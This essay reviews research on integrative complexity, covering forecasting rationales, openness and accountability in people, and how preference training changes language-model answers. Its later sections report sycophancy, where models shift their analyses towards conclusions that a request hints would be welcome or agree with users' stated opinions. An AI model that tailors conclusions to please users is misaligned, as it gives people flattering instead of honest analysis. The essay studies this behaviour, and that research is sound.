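Luck affects the score on a single forecast much more than the average score over a season. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10 percent, and Ana forecasts 10 percent and Ben 30 percent. If the event does not happen, Ana's squared error is 0.01 and Ben's is 0.09. If it happens, Ana's is 0.81 and Ben's is 0.49. Ben therefore scores better one time in ten, even though Ana forecast the true probability.

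Over 50 independent questions like this one, Ana would have the lower total error about 98 percent of the time. A single outcome is too noisy to show her better judgment reliably, so a correlation of .19 for single forecasts is more impressive than it looks.

The larger correlation for forecasters, .51, is based on season averages, which reflect everything that distinguishes one person from another, including knowledge, effort and help from a team. Someone who always writes careful rationales may forecast well for any of these reasons, so the correlation does not mean that a reader can judge the accuracy of a particular forecast from its rationale. Past accuracy predicted a forecaster's later accuracy better than the composite did, with average correlations of .70 and .55 from one season to the next.

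### Why the signal mostly identifies weak rationales

The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Within the bottom three groups, average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 to −0.04. It rose by only 0.01 within the middle three and 0.02 within the top three. The composite score helped identify bad forecasts but barely helped distinguish good ones from excellent ones. The pattern for forecasters was similar but less extreme.

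The way the forecasts were scored probably explains part of this. When the crowd is confident and right, a forecaster can do much worse than the crowd but only slightly better. For example, if the crowd gives an event a 5 percent chance and it does not happen, the crowd's error is 0.0025. A forecaster can beat that by at most 0.0025, but one who said 60 percent loses to the crowd by almost 0.36.

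A rationale may also reveal faults more easily than merits. "My gut tells me they will sign" shows that the writer has no evidence to offer. But a rationale that weighs two sides carefully can still rely on an outdated news report, and a reader can't tell from the rationale alone. If so, highly complex reasoning could accompany either good or bad forecasts, while very simple reasoning would be a modest warning sign.

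### Human raters and length

In the tournament's final season, other forecasters rated rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness, following a checklist of good forecasting habits. The 2026 paper analyses 5,190 rationales that received at least three ratings. The average rating correlated at .62 with the square root of the word count. Using the square root gives each extra word less weight as the text grows, so going from 25 to 100 words raises the square root by the same amount as going from 100 to 225.

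The length of a rationale is almost unrelated to the accuracy of its forecast. The correlation between the two was below .01 in the full dataset and −.03 among the rated rationales. People who wrote longer rationales were somewhat better forecasters over a season, with a correlation of .24, but that doesn't mean their longer rationales came with more accurate forecasts than their shorter ones.

The raters noticed many of the features that predict accuracy, such as verifiable facts, but gave them the wrong weight. They hardly penalised extreme confidence, the strongest negative predictor of accuracy. In a LASSO regression of their ratings, length had the largest weight, elaborative reasoning had a small positive weight and dialectical reasoning had none.

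The ratings had a correlation of only .07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with .23 for the composite. This comparison is a little unfair to the raters, because they did not see the numerical forecasts and GPT-4o did. In the 2025 dataset, where raters judged how helpful a rationale was, their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did, with a correlation of .19 compared with .16. Those ratings still had a correlation of .53 with length. Human ratings can therefore be useful even when raters prefer longer rationales, but a higher rating may reflect more words instead of better judgment.

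### Whether complexity causes the accuracy

The tournament included a randomised experiment that comes close to testing cause and effect. The organisers assigned some forecasters to a probability course that covered comparison classes and common biases. The 2026 paper compares 214 newcomers who took the course with 199 who did not. The trained forecasters used more statistics and facts in their rationales, but the two groups were almost equally accurate, with average scores of −0.12 and −0.13.

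A sample of this size could easily miss a small benefit. In the larger dataset, Karvetski and colleagues estimated that training improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. Still, the newcomers' rationales clearly changed, while any improvement in their forecasts was too small to detect. The trained group also showed more dialectical reasoning, but only in an analysis that did not adjust for length, and their rationales averaged 42.5 words, compared with 29.0 for the untrained group.

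Using a simpler task, Castellón-Flores and colleagues reached the more favourable conclusion that integrative complexity significantly improves decisions. They asked 2,000 people in Mexico to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from a container. Some people saw the number of balls of each colour, while others saw only a combined number for green and blue. The participants explained their choices, and one rater scored the explanations for integrative complexity.

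That claim is stronger than the design supports, because the researchers measured complexity and did not assign it. People who understood the odds may have bet better and also had more to write about. A highly complex answer can also be wrong. The task was to bet on the most likely colour, but in the paper's example of an answer that scored 7 for complexity, the writer chooses red while admitting that red may seem less likely because there are fewer red balls, and justifies the choice by a "long-term strategy".

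*Current research trends on cognition, integrative complexity, and decision-making* (Molina, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers on complexity and decisions and finds the evidence inconclusive. According to the review, simple tasks need less complexity than demanding ones, which is probably why no single correlation can show whether more complex reasoning is more accurate.

### When complexity makes judgment worse

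In their 1993 paper on managers, Tetlock and colleagues describe experiments in which complex thinkers were especially likely to look for meaning in irrelevant information. They made confident predictions when they had only useful evidence, but weakened them when irrelevant details were added, an effect psychologists call dilution.

Suppose a council has approved nine out of ten proposals like the car ban, so 90 percent is a good forecast for the next one. A forecaster then learns that the mayor owns a vintage car and that the meeting will be on a Friday, tries to account for both facts, and lowers the forecast to 70 percent. If 90 percent was right, this raises the expected error from 0.09 to 0.13. The rationale might still score higher for complexity because it includes considerations on both sides.

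Dilution and the advantage of dialectical forecasters may have the same cause. Taking more considerations seriously tends to pull a forecast away from 0 and 100 percent. This improves accuracy when people would otherwise be too confident, as most geopolitical forecasters seem to be, but reduces it when they have good reason to be confident, as a doctor reading a nearly conclusive test may.

Complex reasoning can also delay decisions. Tetlock and colleagues report that complex thinkers tended to procrastinate or pass the decision to someone else when costs and benefits were hard to weigh. Simple thinkers were quicker to recognise when more thought would help little. Delay can be wise if better evidence is coming, but a city that spends ten years studying car exhaust has in effect decided to allow it during that time.

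An uncompromising opponent can exploit someone who looks for a fair balance. If one side treats every demand as partly legitimate and the other never gives way, the midpoint moves towards the side that asks for more. In bargaining experiments cited in the 1993 paper, complex thinkers were more likely to find agreements that benefited both sides, but such an agreement requires an opponent who also wants one. Neville Chamberlain, whose policy was more complex than Winston Churchill's, agreed in 1938 to let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia in return for peace, and German troops occupied Prague less than six months later.

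This example is weaker evidence than the dilution experiments. Chamberlain also had to consider Britain's military readiness, and a complex thinker can conclude that an opponent will not keep promises. The danger comes from assuming that both sides' demands deserve some weight. That assumption often leads to a high complexity score, but reasoning can score high without it.

### Complex arguments for a bad position

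Philip Tetlock, David Armor and Randall Peterson studied the American debate over slavery before the Civil War. Slavery's extreme opponents and extreme defenders both tended to argue simply. The most complex thinkers were more common in the political centre, among Free-Soil Republicans and the Democrats who supported James Buchanan. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise the study, these centrists wanted compromises that would preserve the Union, avoid war and permit slavery in many states.

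Such a position could earn a high score. A politician might argue that slavery is wrong, that abolishing it by force would cause a war, and that confining it to the states where it already exists would limit the wrong while keeping the peace. This argument includes a trade-off and a policy to manage it, so it could score 5, while "Slavery is a crime and must end now" would score 1.

The abolitionists argued simply, but they were right that slavery had to end. Supporters of compromise treated the freedom of millions of enslaved people as something to trade for political stability, and enslaved people had no part in making that trade. The complexity score measures whether a writer weighed two values, but not whether the weights were defensible. The most committed defenders of slavery also argued simply, so simplicity was no guide to the right answer either.

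The centrists who feared that the conflict would lead to war were correct. But someone could have predicted the war perfectly while supporting either side, so accurate forecasting would not have settled the moral question. Evidence that complex thinkers forecast better is therefore weak support for trusting their moral judgments. An AI answer to a question such as the car ban usually includes both a forecast of the ban's effects and a judgment about which effects matter most.

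### From people to models

The tournament studies all scored people's rationales, and several features of those results may not carry over to language models.

The larger correlations come from comparing people who differ in knowledge, ability and effort. Most of those differences disappear when two answers come from the same model, because the same parameters produced both. A correlation of .51 among forecasters therefore does not imply that a model's complex answers will be better than its simple ones. Comparing different models reintroduces some of the differences, but a newer model's answers could be both more complex and more accurate because its developers improved several things at once.

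Models may also rarely make the mistakes that account for most of the composite's ability to predict accuracy. Human rationales in the 2026 paper had a median length of only 35 words, and the composite worked best at identifying the weakest ones. If an assistant almost always gives evidence and mentions the other side, its rationales may fall mainly in the range where scores are of little use for predicting accuracy. The composite passed a test on new forecasters and new questions, but those forecasters were also people.

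A rationale may have little to do with how the forecast was made. The 2026 paper acknowledges that people leave out some of their reasons and invent others afterwards. The problem is clearest when a model states its forecast before explaining it, because the explanation cannot have affected the forecast.

A researcher can ask a model the same question many times about an event that happened after its training data ended, and check whether its more complex rationales come with smaller errors. The model's knowledge and ability stay constant, which is impossible with people. To learn whether complexity causes smaller errors, the researcher would also have to vary the complexity, for example by randomly choosing whether the model must argue for the opposite outcome before it gives a probability.

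## Whether complex answers show an open mind

Integrative complexity grew out of research on rigid and flexible thinking. Among people, it correlates with several kinds of openness, but most of the correlations are small. Little of the evidence covers the most direct test of openness, whether someone changes their mind when given a good reason.

### Three meanings of openness

Openness to experience is a personality trait, and people who have a lot of it enjoy new ideas, art and unfamiliar situations. Actively open-minded thinking is a habit of looking for evidence against one's own opinion and giving it fair weight. Willingness to revise a view is a behaviour that can be seen only when good evidence arrives. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, someone may love experimental theatre but never question their opinion of the car ban, or be able to list every objection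 to that opinion and still never change it.

The most detailed evidence on openness as a personality trait comes from the 1993 study of managers by Tetlock and colleagues. In assessments at Berkeley, 131 business students wrote stories about six pictures, and two coders scored the stories for integrative complexity. The students averaged 2.2. Each student's average score was compared with a factor that the researchers identified as openness to experience. The correlation was .34, which means the two measures shared about 12 percent of their variation.

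The true figure is probably lower. The researchers built the factor only from measures that had already correlated above .25 with complexity in the same students, so some of the agreement is likely due to chance and would not appear in a new sample. The factor also mostly reflected creativity, intuition and an interest in art, which are weak evidence of how a person treats an objection.

Complexity correlated more strongly with conscientiousness, at −.43. Trained observers also spent a weekend with 94 of the students. Students who scored higher on complexity tended to describe themselves as empathic, but the observers tended to find them critical, hostile and inconsiderate. Of the 100 items on one of the observers' rating forms, 18 correlated significantly with complexity, when chance alone would produce about five. The observers may simply have preferred cooperative participants, but their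 ratings don't support the idea that people who write about several viewpoints are especially good listeners.

The closest evidence on actively open-minded thinking concerns dogmatism and tolerance. In a 1989 experiment on accountability, described below, more dogmatic students wrote slightly less complex thoughts (a correlation of −.21). Among the British MPs Tetlock studied in 1984, the correlation between complexity and tolerance of opposing opinions was much larger, at .52. But the political scientist Robert Putnam's team had rated the MPs' tolerance from the same interviews that the complexity passages came from. An MP who said the other party had a point could therefore score higher on both measures for the same remark.

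The 1993 paper's flattering portrait of complex thinkers includes a willingness to change their minds. However, the study relied on questionnaires, observers' impressions and management exercises, and did not record whether students revised an opinion when they met contrary evidence. In the dilution experiments described in the previous section, complex thinkers changed their predictions in response to irrelevant details, which suggests that people can also change their minds too easily.

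### Ideology and the choice of topic

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, and studies of integrative complexity have found evidence for both sides. One theory, the "rigidity of the right", predicts that complexity falls steadily from left to right. A rival theory predicts that extremists on the left and right think more simply than moderates.

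The MPs' scores in Tetlock's 1984 study did not fully fit either theory. The 41 moderate socialists averaged 3.07, the 24 moderate conservatives 2.65, the 12 extreme socialists 2.17 and the 12 extreme conservatives 1.97. The two extreme groups did not differ significantly. The rigidity theory cannot explain why the extreme socialists scored low, and the theory about extremists cannot explain why the moderate socialists scored higher than the moderate conservatives. Tetlock's explanation, that people reason more complexly when they care about two conflicting values, fits all four groups.

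Being in power could also explain part of the pattern. The Labour Party was in government during the interviews, and earlier research had found that politicians make simpler public statements in opposition than in power. Tetlock replied that the interviews were confidential and that moderate conservatives, who were in opposition, still scored higher than extreme socialists on the government's side. Being in power therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, but it could still account for the 0.42 gap between the two moderate groups.

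In *Are Conservatives Really More Simple-Minded than Liberals?* (2016), Lucian Conway and colleagues challenged the broader conclusion, arguing that the difference depends on the topic. The paper reported four studies with more than 2,500 participants, mostly college students. Three scored integrative complexity, including one of candidates in the 2004 presidential election. They found little or no overall difference between liberals and conservatives, but each group was more complex on some topics. According to Hot Air's *Study* (2016), conservative students gave more complex answers about the death penalty, socialism and refugees, and liberal students did so about premarital sex, biblical truth and alcohol.

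The remaining study made small changes to a widely used dogmatism questionnaire so that it brought liberal concerns to mind. Liberals could then appear significantly more dogmatic than conservatives. The topics a questionnaire brings to mind can therefore skew its results, just as badly chosen essay topics can.

Conway points out in *Are conservatives really simple-minded?* (In-Mind) that the integrative complexity studies in an influential 2003 meta-analysis had a total of only 307 participants, compared with more than 2,000 in the new studies. The new sample is clearly better for comparing topics, but its more than 40 topics included crossword puzzles, bingo and roller coasters, on which nobody would expect a political difference. Averaging over such topics would shrink a real difference on political ones. Conway also acknowledges that some of the team's earlier work on American presidents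 found conservatives simpler. The title of a 2019 meta-analysis by Houck and Conway, listed by the University of Montana, indicates that politicians and the public may differ in this respect.

The coders' own politics could also affect the scores. Conway asked former coders from the laboratory about their views, and all eight who replied leaned liberal. Although the coders did not know who had written each paragraph, the most liberal ones gave liberal politicians slightly higher scores than the more moderate ones did. The effect was tiny and the sample very small, so it cannot explain the earlier findings, but it is a reason to check whether a model rater gives higher scores to answers from one political side.

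Both Conway and Tetlock later joined a test of whether people change their minds. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), researchers who disagreed about ideology designed the studies together. They listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity. The only one they all accepted as valid and unbiased was how far people update a belief when they see evidence for it.

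Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence in favour of each, and rated them again. Some statements suited liberals, such as that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others suited conservatives, such as that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the first study, with 2,455 people, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, with 3,726 people, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less in both studies, although in the first this was clear only when extremity was measured by general ideology.

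The differences are so small that knowing a person's ideology barely helps predict whether they will respond to evidence. The test also treats a larger change in rating as less rigid, which is not always right. In the first study, the evidence was a single sentence about research at a named university, and a careful reader might reasonably change their rating by only 5 points. Because the studies measured only changes in ratings, they don't show whether people who write in a more complex way update their views more.

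For AI answers, the clearest lesson from the ideology research is that the choice of questions can affect complexity scores. Conservative answers might look more complex on a benchmark with many questions about refugees and the death penalty than on one about alcohol and premarital sex. A model's average score on either benchmark would be weak evidence of a general habit of thought.

### What people write when they expect to be challenged

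A person's writing can also be more or less complex depending on the audience they expect. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups. They all wrote down their thoughts about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment, and rated their opinions on these issues.

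Some participants expected no one to hold them to account. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Half of the groups wrote their thoughts before rating their opinions, and half wrote them afterwards. Two coders scored the thoughts, and their scores correlated at .87.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinions rated first | Opinion, thoughts written first (7 = most liberal) |
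|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who expected an audience with unknown views, and had not yet committed themselves, wrote the most complex thoughts. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism, meaning that they tried to think of objections before someone else could raise them. Their opinions stayed close to those of the group with no audience, so they did not just move to the middle of the scale. People who knew the audience's views shifted their own opinions towards those views, and the complexity of their thoughts rose much less.

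Accountability had the opposite effect on people who had already stated an opinion. They wrote simpler thoughts than people with no audience, apparently because they were collecting reasons why they had been right. Expecting to be challenged can therefore encourage self-criticism before a decision and self-justification after it.

The increase was modest in absolute terms, since an average of 2.05 is roughly the level of an answer that qualifies its verdict without describing another view. An earlier experiment by Tetlock, published in 1983, gives the finding some support. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, people who knew their audience's views shifted their positions towards those views, but their thinking did not become more complex. People who did not know their audience's views thought in more complex ways and did not shift their positions.

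Political leanings affected the 1989 scores as well. The participants were mostly liberal and wrote 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Complexity rose with the number of conservative thoughts (a correlation of .34) but hardly at all with the number of liberal ones (.07), because a conservative thought usually qualified an otherwise liberal argument. In a mostly conservative group, liberal thoughts might have been the ones that qualified the argument.

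### Better thinking or a better impression

One of the main questions in Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, is whether an audience changes how people think or only what they are willing to write.

In the 1989 experiment, people moved towards the audience's view only when they had first written down their thoughts, so these changes in opinion were not purely automatic. Such a shift seems easier to explain as impression management, since agreeing with a discussion partner avoids an argument, but some people may have imagined the issue from the other person's position and been partly persuaded. Adjusting for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts made the shift smaller but did not eliminate it.

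The evidence of a change in thinking is better for complexity. The researchers promised every group that their written thoughts would be confidential, and told them that the discussion partner would see only their opinion ratings. The participants therefore had little reason to write notes that would impress others, although they might have used them to practise making a good impression.

A study in which people judged a murder trial makes impression management even less plausible. People who were told they would have to justify their verdict relied less on whichever evidence they had seen first, but only if they were told before seeing the evidence. If they were merely trying to appear balanced, telling them afterwards should have worked too. Expecting to justify their verdict seems to have changed how they took in the evidence, which they could not redo later.

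The trial study scored people's writing, varied when they learned about the audience, and checked whether their judgments improved. A higher complexity score alone could not have distinguished careful thought from careful presentation.

### How far a trained model resembles an accountable person

The first section's comparison between preference training and an unknown audience holds up to a point. An answer that deals with the obvious objections is more likely to satisfy raters who disagree. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock described complex rhetoric as one sign that a leader is comfortable being accountable to a varied public. A company that wants both supporters and opponents of the car ban to like its assistant has a similar problem.

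The comparison fails in an important way because participants in the 1989 experiment expected a conversation in which the other person could challenge their weak points. A rater who compares two finished answers may never ask a follow-up question, so an answer can win by sounding as if its writer had considered the objections. Training then makes similar answers more likely, whether or not anything like self-criticism produced them.

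The kind of rater also matters. The National Academies similarly note that the effect of accountability on intelligence analysts may depend on whether the people they answer to have known views, tolerate dissent, and care about the reasoning process or only the accuracy of the conclusion. A rater who checks whether the trade-off about buses makes sense gives a model's developer a very different signal from one who likes any answer that contains a trade-off.

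Sometimes, though, the audience's opinion is known. A user who writes "I've always thought cars should be banned, so should my city do it?" would probably welcome a yes. If raters tend to prefer agreement in such cases, training can teach a model to detect these clues and answer accordingly. The human experiments would then suggest that the same training has two effects: more complex answers to neutral questions, and more agreement when the user's opinion is clear. A researcher who tested only neutral questions could easily miss the second effect.

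### What openness could mean for a model

For a model, openness can mean changing an answer for a relevant reason and keeping it when a user merely insists. Suppose a model has recommended the car ban. If the user adds that the city's only bus company has just closed, the model should reconsider, because people who cannot walk far would no longer have the bus as an alternative to driving into the centre. If the user only writes "No, you're wrong", the model should keep its answer, because the message adds almost no information about cars or buses.

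A researcher needs to measure both reactions. A simple summary is

openness = share of answers changed after a relevant reason − share changed after mere insistence.

A model that changes 80 percent of its answers after a relevant reason but 75 percent after insistence scores only 5 points. One that changes 60 percent after a reason and 10 percent after insistence scores 50. The researcher should also repeat some questions without an objection, because a model's answers can vary between samples. The researcher should also check that each reason justifies a different answer, since a model should not change its answer every time a user mentions a fact about the topic.

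The complexity of the reply is a poor guide to this kind of openness. Both of the following could come after a user has insisted, without giving a reason, that the ban is a bad idea:

> You may be right. A ban would clean the air, but it would limit people's freedom to travel as they choose. Charging drivers would protect some of that freedom and still reduce exhaust, so I would now recommend a charge.

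> I still recommend the ban. You have told me that you disagree but not why, so I have no reason to change my answer.

The first reply would get a 5 and the second a 1 under the unofficial scoring used for the earlier examples. But the user has given the model no reason to abandon the ban, and freedom to travel was just as relevant before the objection. "In that case, the city should wait" would also score 1, although it is a sensible change of mind after the news about the bus company.

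Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. Much of the early work tested whether models agree with opinions that users state. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether a model's analysis changes when the request suggests a desired result but the user states no belief.

Researchers created artificial price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, and built the true effect of the mergers into the data. They then asked 14 models to estimate that effect, with and without irrelevant cues about which result would be welcome. The evidence was the same in both cases, so a reliable analyst should have reached the same conclusion.

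The models most likely to find the right answer under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions in response to the cues. Allen and Peterson suggest that the same abilities may explain both results. A model that can analyse the data in several defensible ways has more ways to reach a welcome conclusion, and one that interprets requests well is better at identifying that conclusion.

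The trade-off may arise partly because a model that seldom finds the right answer has fewer right answers to give up. The study also used only one kind of task, and the 14 models differed in much more than their preference training. It is therefore good evidence that a capable model can still be unstable, but weak evidence about what causes the instability.

The study varies irrelevant cues but not relevant reasons, so it tests only half of openness. A model that never changed its conclusion would pass, even if it ignored a correction to the data. The study's two measures, intelligence and integrity, assess whether conclusions are right and whether they are stable, not how the models connect different viewpoints. No published study of sycophancy or belief revision in models seems to have also scored the integrative complexity of the answers it tested.

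The method that Bowes and colleagues used on people could fill much of this gap. A researcher could have a model rate political statements, present it with either real evidence or a user's insistence, and then have it rate the statements again and explain its ratings in writing. Qualified scorers would score the explanations for complexity without knowing whether the ratings had changed. Complexity would be a useful sign of openness if higher scores went with larger rating changes after evidence and smaller ones after insistence. If higher scores went with larger changes in both cases, complexity would be a sign that the model produces good-sounding reasons to agree.

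## What preference training changes in model answers

No published study seems to have scored integrative complexity, or its components, differentiation and integration, in both a base model and its preference-trained version. Existing studies measure related things, such as how long the answers are, which side they take, how much they vary and how many viewpoints they cover. These studies make it fairly likely that trained models mention more than one side in a single answer more often than base models do, but they offer almost no evidence about whether trained models are better at connecting the sides.

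### Llama 2 before and after training

The most useful comparison is still an early one, on models now very old. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, the assistant Meta made from it. They collected five answers from each model to each of 434 short, contested questions, such as "Is Pluto a planet?"

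In one sample, the base model answered the Pluto question with one short sentence saying that Pluto is not a planet. Llama 2 Chat gave the official definition of a planet, explained which part of it Pluto fails to meet, and added that some astronomers still dispute the definition. Across all the questions, the average answer length rose from 37 words to 412.

GPT-4 labelled each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while most of the chat model's were "both". The paper shows the counts in a bar chart without percentages, so the size of the shift is uncertain. The chat model's five answers to a question also had the same label more often than the base model's did.

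The wording became more uniform too. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of word stems that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The average rose from .17 for the base model to .36 for the chat model. Length is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Longer answers have more chances to share words, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged only 98 words and overlapped even more, at .45.

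A "both" label is at most evidence of differentiation. GPT-4 was told to use this label for any answer that gives information from both perspectives, whether or not the answer treats both as legitimate or explains how they relate. It might give "both" to an answer that mentions the drivers' objections only to call them nonsense, although that answer's complexity score would be 1. It would give "yes" to the earlier answer about clean air and busy shops reinforcing each other, although that answer scores 5.

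Some answers may have got the label because the model contradicted itself. When the researchers asked whether the entropy of the universe always increases, Llama 2 Chat first wrote that it does, but concluded that it "does not necessarily always increase". In between, it explained that the second law of thermodynamics applies only to isolated systems. It never connected the two claims by saying that the answer depends on whether the universe is an isolated system.

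The questions also include some with a correct answer, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. On those, moving from "no" to "both" would be a step towards false balance.

### How much of the change comes from preferences

Meta trained Llama 2 Chat on example answers and then on human preferences, so comparing the base model with the chat model measures the combined effect of both stages. If the example answers were long and covered both sides, the model could have learned to write that way before preference training. Isolating the effect of preference training would require the version of the model between the two stages, which the study did not include.

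The researchers tested how well a base model can answer questions without further training. Before each new question, they put instructions and three example questions with answers written by people. In a stronger version, the examples were the other test questions most similar to the new one, with Llama 2 Chat's answers. GPT-4 rated the depth of the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | Average words | Similarity between samples | Depth |
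|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37 | .17 | 1.49 |
| Base model with human-written examples | 203 | .23 | 3.18 |
| Base model with the chat model's answers as examples | 321 | .24 | 4.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 412 | .36 | 4.48 |

The human-written examples alone closed 44 percent of the gap in length and 57 percent of the gap in depth. Using the chat model's answers as examples closed about 76 percent of the gap in length and 84 percent of the gap in depth. A base model's low complexity score could therefore be due more to how a researcher asked the question than to what the model can write.

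The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the problem with a much larger base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a series of dated news items. The textbook suggests that the most compelling way to understand RLHF is through its effect on style.

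In the Llama 2 study, the base model imitated the chat model most closely when its prompt also contained a summary of the chat model's answer. The best of five attempts then had a word similarity of .31 with that answer, compared with .36 between the chat model's own answers. This is good evidence that the base model could write such an answer once given the main points, but poor evidence that it would have thought of them itself.

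Prompting reproduced much less of the sameness. Even with the chat model's own answers as examples, similarity between samples rose only from .17 to .24. Training therefore seems to make a model give nearly the same answer each time, which examples in a prompt mostly don't do. The table can't show which stage of training is responsible, but earlier work by Robert Kirk and colleagues points to preference training. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports their finding that RLHF reduces diversity more than training on example answers does.

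### More views in each answer, fewer across answers

Other research also finds that preference training reduces variety. Nie and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF concentrated a model's answers to opinion surveys on a few options, and others in which people wrote more similar texts when a trained model helped them. These findings don't contradict the Llama 2 result, because they concern variation between answers, while the Llama 2 result concerns what a single answer contains.

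Suppose there are six common opinions about the car ban. A base model gives one opinion per answer, and over many samples it gives all six. After preference training, the model mentions the same two opinions every time. Differentiation within answers has risen because each answer now includes two opinions instead of one, but even a large group of users would see only two of the six.

In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, Overton pluralism has increased within the answer and distributional pluralism has decreased across answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* describes the change in Llama 2 this way, but reaches a more optimistic conclusion than the example suggests. The researchers asked GPT-4 how much information in the base model's answers was missing from the chat model's answer to the same question. Base answers with a lot of such information tended to be unhelpful, such as blocks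 of computer code. Most of the useful information also appeared in the chat model's answer.

That test could miss the four lost opinions. With five samples per question, an opinion that appears in 5 percent of the base model's answers has a 23 percent chance of appearing in any of them. GPT-4 also judged what was helpful, and it may have rated unusual opinions low. The study is decent evidence that training did not remove the information the base model gave most often, but weaker evidence about minority views.

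Research on recent models suggests that these views are lost at some stage. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used 195 *New York Times* debates, in each of which several invited writers answered the same question. The study gave these questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax. An argument counted as unique if no other member of its group, human writers or models, made substantially the same one in that debate. By this measure, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. For longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 percent.

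The design probably exaggerates the gap, because editors tend to invite writers who will disagree with each other, and because the researchers represented each model by its single most typical argument, which removes any variation between that model's answers. When they asked each model for a deliberately varied set of essays, the unique share rose to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini. Even then, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models produced 98.1 percent of the arguments made by several people, but 67.8 percent of those made by only one person.

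One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep the hygiene habits that prevent disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took the same position. The others argued, for example, that standards of hygiene depend on culture or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

A scorer might give the models' position a 2 or 3, because it separates useful cleanliness from pointless cleanliness, and give some of the human arguments a 1. Five nearly identical essays could then have a higher average complexity than nine different ones, even though a newspaper that published only the five would offer a much poorer debate.

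The models also took a strong position less often than people did, in 63.4 percent of essays on yes-or-no questions compared with 76.1 percent. Kim and colleagues found that models tended to repeat general, hedged supporting points where people used concrete ones. Hedging can raise a score from 1 to 2, as earlier examples showed, but a writer often needs concrete detail to state a trade-off. For example, it is hard to explain how a ban would affect access without mentioning something like the buses.

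*Argument Collapse* did not test base models, so it can't show that preference training caused the convergence. The five developers probably trained their base models on much of the same text, which might be enough to produce similar essays.

The same limitation applies to the largest study of variety in factual content. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 systems about 155 topics, using 200 prompts for each topic, and split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated

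diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is the share of claims in each group. The result can be read as the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one claim makes up 70 percent of the total and the other three 10 percent each, it is about 2.6.

Every system was less diverse than a baseline made from the top 40 Google results. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026), the best system scored 2,621 and web search 3,110, so the system was about 16 percent below search. The article's figure of nearly 19 percent is how far search was above the system.

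All 27 models had already been trained to follow instructions. Newer models were generally more diverse than older ones, so assistants do not have to become narrower with each generation. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. But without base versions for comparison, the study can't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of changes in data or model size. The method also splits answers into separate claims, so it would give the same result whether or not a model had connected them.

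### What raters reward

Whether preference training raises complexity depends on which features raters tend to choose, and on whether those features come with differentiation, integration or neither.

Length is the most obvious candidate. In the Llama 2 study, GPT-4 rated Llama 2 Chat's 412-word answers as more helpful than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 98-word answers (4.78 to 4.37) and much deeper (4.48 to 3.08), but less factual (4.26 to 4.65). The two models differ in more than length, and readers may really find a longer answer more helpful. Still, a developer who trained on the helpfulness ratings would have favoured the model whose answers were longer and rated less factual. People also tend to favour length, which was the strongest influence on the human ratings of forecasters' rationales.

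A preference for length probably raises differentiation more than integration, because adding another view can take a paragraph, whereas connecting two views may take only a sentence. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for a paragraph about a second view and 0.1 for a sentence explaining how the two views conflict. By the formula in the first section, an answer with the extra paragraph would win 62 percent of comparisons with an otherwise identical answer, while one with the extra sentence would win only 52 percent. Training would therefore push the model more strongly towards a score of 3 than towards a score of 5.

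Some developers of preference data try to prevent this. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human choices, annotators should lean slightly towards the shorter of two answers that seem equally good, and the complexity of the language should rarely affect the ranking directly. "Complexity" here means how advanced the language is for the intended reader, which has little to do with integrative complexity. Annotators who follow these rules would have no reason to reward padding, but the rules don't specifically reward connecting different views either. Annotators under time pressure may also depart from the guidelines.

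Giving each view its own bullet makes the views easy to tell apart, which may help an answer reach a score of 3. But lists encourage writers to leave out the sentences that explain how one item affects another. The *HelpSteer3* guidelines allow annotators to prefer an answer slightly for minor differences in clarity and formatting, so they could choose a tidy list when two answers are otherwise close.

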